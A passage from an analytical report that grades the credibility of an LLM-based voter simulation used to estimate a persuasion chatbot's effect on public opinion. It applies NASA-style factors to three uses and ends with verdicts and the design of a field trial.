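| **Use assessment** | 1 | 1 (none) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |
| **Uncertainty** | 1 | 1 (none) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |
| **Robustness** | 2 | 2 (none) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| **Technical review** | 2 | 1 (none) | 3 (1) | 4 (2) |

The table leaves out the two management factors, since a competent team can reach level 2 on both by keeping good records.

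**Data pedigree.** Use A has no requirement for data pedigree because volunteers will test whatever the simulation selects. In use B, the developer should at least know the sources of the significant data, because the language model may have learned from the trials later used as a check. Use C depends entirely on the voters' simulated reactions, so the data behind those reactions must be traceable and accurate. The level is 0 because nobody outside the language model's developer can trace its training data.

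**Verification.** An informal check is enough for A, where a bug might waste a place in the list of experiments. B needs documented checks of every component, because an error in how opinions spread directly changes the total. C needs rigorous checks, because no trial would expose a bug. Fixed weights and tests of the surrounding code can get the simulation to level 2.

**Input pedigree.** Use A needs only a rough description of the inputs, because all forty tactics face the same voters and network. Use B needs documented inputs with estimated uncertainty, because it compares a total with a limit. Use C needs accurate inputs. The simulation reaches level 2 because its profiles are traceable, although its social network and number of conversations are estimates.

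That number is easy to get wrong. The chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* raised universal basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Over the eight weeks, people assigned the arguments in favour averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those assigned the arguments against averaged 1.8. At that pace, a year would bring roughly 12 to 20 such conversations, whereas a simulation in which Ana discusses the policy every day would give her 365.

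**Use assessment.** This would be the simulation's first use, so it can score no higher than level 1. That is enough for A, because every simulation needs a first use and choosing experiments is a safe one. B should come after similar but smaller uses. C should differ only slightly from earlier successful uses and lie within the domain of validation, which NASA's level 3 does not require.

**Uncertainty.** Use A is a ranking, so describing the uncertainty in words is enough. Use B needs numbers because the developer will compare the result with a limit, and use C needs numbers that cover every known source of error. The simulation is at level 1 because the developer can measure how much its runs vary but has no figure for how much simulated people differ from real ones.

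**Robustness** is the only factor on which A needs level 2, because a ranking that changes with the choice of simulator is useless. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that replacing one kind of simulated listener with another changed how leading language models ranked as persuaders. B and C need level 3 because a change in prompt format might move the result across the limit. The developer has tested only a few variants, because each run takes 3.65 million replies even if every adult answers only one prompt a day.

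**Technical review.** A colleague's informal review is enough for A. For B, the reviewers should be independent, because the developer gains from a low estimate. For C, independent reviewers should also reproduce the results, because no other evidence could reveal a mistake. So far the developer's own staff have carried out a formal review, which is level 2.

### Why validation stays at level 1

For validation, use A needs only a sound concept, because the volunteers' results will correct a bad ranking. In use B, trials supply the direct effect and the simulation supplies how it fades and spreads, so the simulation's output should match data from a similar system. In use C, nothing else would expose an error, so every important output has to match data from users of the real chatbot.

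The best argument for a higher level is that some simulated people now give realistic answers. But realism turns out to be a poor guide to whether a simulation gets the effect of an intervention right. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and had three language models answer as each participant:

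| Average error, in percentage points | Language models | Simple regression models |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual answers** | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| **Effects of the interventions** | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted answers about as accurately as the regressions did, but their error in predicting effects was twice as large. An error of 9 points is more than four times the regulator's limit. Tuning for realism could make the effect estimates worse, since the prompt that produced the most realistic answers increased their error in eight of nine comparisons.

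The three language models were small, older ones, and much of the error came from predictions of behaviour. Newer models can also be inaccurate. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 very long profiles of real participants and still found substantial bias in its estimates for two experiments on opt-in and opt-out choices.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a framework by Perkowski that helps to explain such errors. Suppose that each simulated answer contains a bias specific to the person, *η*, and another that comes from the prompt for the experimental condition, *β*. Subtracting the answers without the chatbot (condition 0) from those with it (condition 1) removes *η*, because it is the same in both. If the two biases do not interact, the average simulated effect is

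$$\text{simulated effect} = \tau + (\beta_1 - \beta_0)$$

where *τ* is the true effect. If the prompt that contains the chatbot's arguments makes people 0.9 points too agreeable and the other prompt has no bias, a true shift of 0.5 points comes out as 1.4. Adding more simulated people will not help, because they all receive the same kinds of prompt.

Other research suggests that such biases could be large and differ between language models. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. Their error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about a third, when the correct share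 was half. If the developer replaced the first model with the second, Ana could change from accepting too many arguments to accepting too few.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared simulated users' replies with what real users wrote next in the same conversations. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of chatbot replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It seemed to react to whether the chatbot was correct, and it sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to be defending. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude models came closer to real users, so the developer has to test the particular model it uses.

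Some evidence points the other way. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) found that the same AI persuader got comparable scores in debates with people and with simulated versions of them. Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates it after each message. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, while real people scored 80 and an ordinary prompted language model about 65. A language model awarded the scores in both studies, so they are closer to a test of believability than a measure of changed opinions.

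*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to validating a simulated population. The study copied real Twitter networks and simulated how users' opinions developed during the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US election. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error for an individual was 0.150 in one case and 0.121 in the other, equivalent to 7.5 and about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Both errors were less than half that of the best traditional model. Individual errors may also partly cancel out in an average over many people. But the study inferred opinions from the sentiment of tweets and had no chatbot in it, so it cannot show that a simulation would predict a chatbot's effect.

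### Verdicts

**Use A is acceptable.** The simulation meets every goal, and the volunteers will correct many of its mistakes. The developer should keep the two randomly chosen experiments and repeat the ranking with a different simulator. If the two rankings have little in common, the developer should choose all the experiments by other means.

**Use B is not acceptable yet.** With a yellow grade, the simulation falls one level short on six of the eight factors, and with a red grade it falls short on all eight. The estimate of 1.4 points is below the limit of 2, but an error factor of 1.2 would raise it to 1.68 and a factor of 2 to 2.8. The developer has no record of past forecasts that would justify the smaller factor. In the meantime, the developer could extend its limited release in stages and measure the effect at each one.

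**Use C is unacceptable**, both for declaring the chatbot safe and for setting a threshold.

The table lists what would close each gap:

| Factor | For use B | For use C |
|---|---|---|
| **Data pedigree** | Switch to a language model with published training data | No known study would be enough; use an agent-based model with rules from documented experiments |
| **Verification** | No gap | Test the whole program rigorously, which is realistic only for an agent-based model |
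| **Validation** | Run a year-long randomised trial in a neighbouring state and survey users' friends as well | Release the chatbot in randomly chosen towns in the same state and survey users and non-users |
| **Input pedigree** | No gap | Measure a representative sample of users' conversations and social contacts for a year |
| **Use assessment** | Forecast the results of two smaller releases before relying on the simulation | Forecast several releases of nearly the same size |
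| **Uncertainty** | Vary the main inputs over realistic ranges and report the spread of results | Also include the errors found in trials with real people |
| **Robustness** | Repeat the simulation with several language models, prompt formats and networks | The same |
| **Technical review** | Have the regulator appoint independent reviewers | Also have the reviewers reproduce the results |

The validation trials should measure behaviour as well as opinion, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does. Li and Ji found that belief and action correlated at only 0.11 among real participants but at 0.39 in one language model's ordinary simulated answers. A simulation with that flaw would overstate how often a change of mind leads to action.

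Random assignment matters too. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that records of ordinary conversations are much closer to real life than tightly controlled experiments, but are not designed to separate cause from effect. Records alone could show that heavy users came to favour the policy, but not that the chatbot had persuaded them.

A hybrid design might make the robustness tests feasible. *SocioVerse2* (2026) simulates 1,000 users per event, using a language model for the 300 most influential and active users and rules for the rest. If the invented simulation used a language model for 300 of its 10,000 users and rules for the others, it would need about 110,000 replies a run instead of 3.65 million. The developer would then have to validate the rules and the link between the two groups.

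Narrower uses would avoid some of this work. In use B, the developer could use the simulation only to find which assumption about spread matters most, rather than to estimate the total shift, and then study that assumption in people. In use C, the developer could use the simulation only to raise alarms.

### Grading again after a field trial

If the developer first offered the chatbot in 20 randomly chosen towns, withheld it from 20 others, and surveyed users and non-users after a year, decision-makers would have some data on the real system before a statewide release. The simulation's influence in use B would then fall from 3 to 2. At that level, NASA's matrix is yellow for both significant and catastrophic consequences, so the grade would no longer depend on whether the policy resembles a tax rise or an end to vaccination.

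The trial does not provide enough data to lower the influence to 1. If the change in average opinion varies between towns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error on the chatbot's effect is about

$$1.96 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 0.93 \text{ points}$$

The trial can therefore distinguish a shift of 2 points from no shift, but not from a shift of 1.4. To get a margin of 0.3 points, the developer would need about 190 towns in each group.

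A trial of individuals would reduce the simulation's influence less, because it could measure the direct effect but not the spread. The estimate of the spread would still depend on the simulation.

The town trial can also close some of the gaps. If the developer publishes its forecast for the 40 towns in advance and the result falls within an agreed distance of it, validation rises to at least level 2, the forecast counts as an earlier use, and the developer has a measured error to include in its uncertainty. Data pedigree, robustness and technical review would each still be one level short. The developer can close these gaps without studying more people, by changing the language model, running more variants and accepting independent reviewers. It should change the language model before the trial, because a match obtained with the old model would be little evidence that the new one is accurate.

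The forecast could also fail. If the simulation predicts 1.4 points for the towns and the trial measures 4, the influence still falls to 2 and the grade is still yellow, but validation stays at level 1. The regulator should then rely on the trial and refuse the release, since even the low end of the trial's margin of error, about 3.1 points, is above the limit.

Use C has no equivalent improvement. Once the developer relies on trial data as well as the simulation, it has moved to use B.
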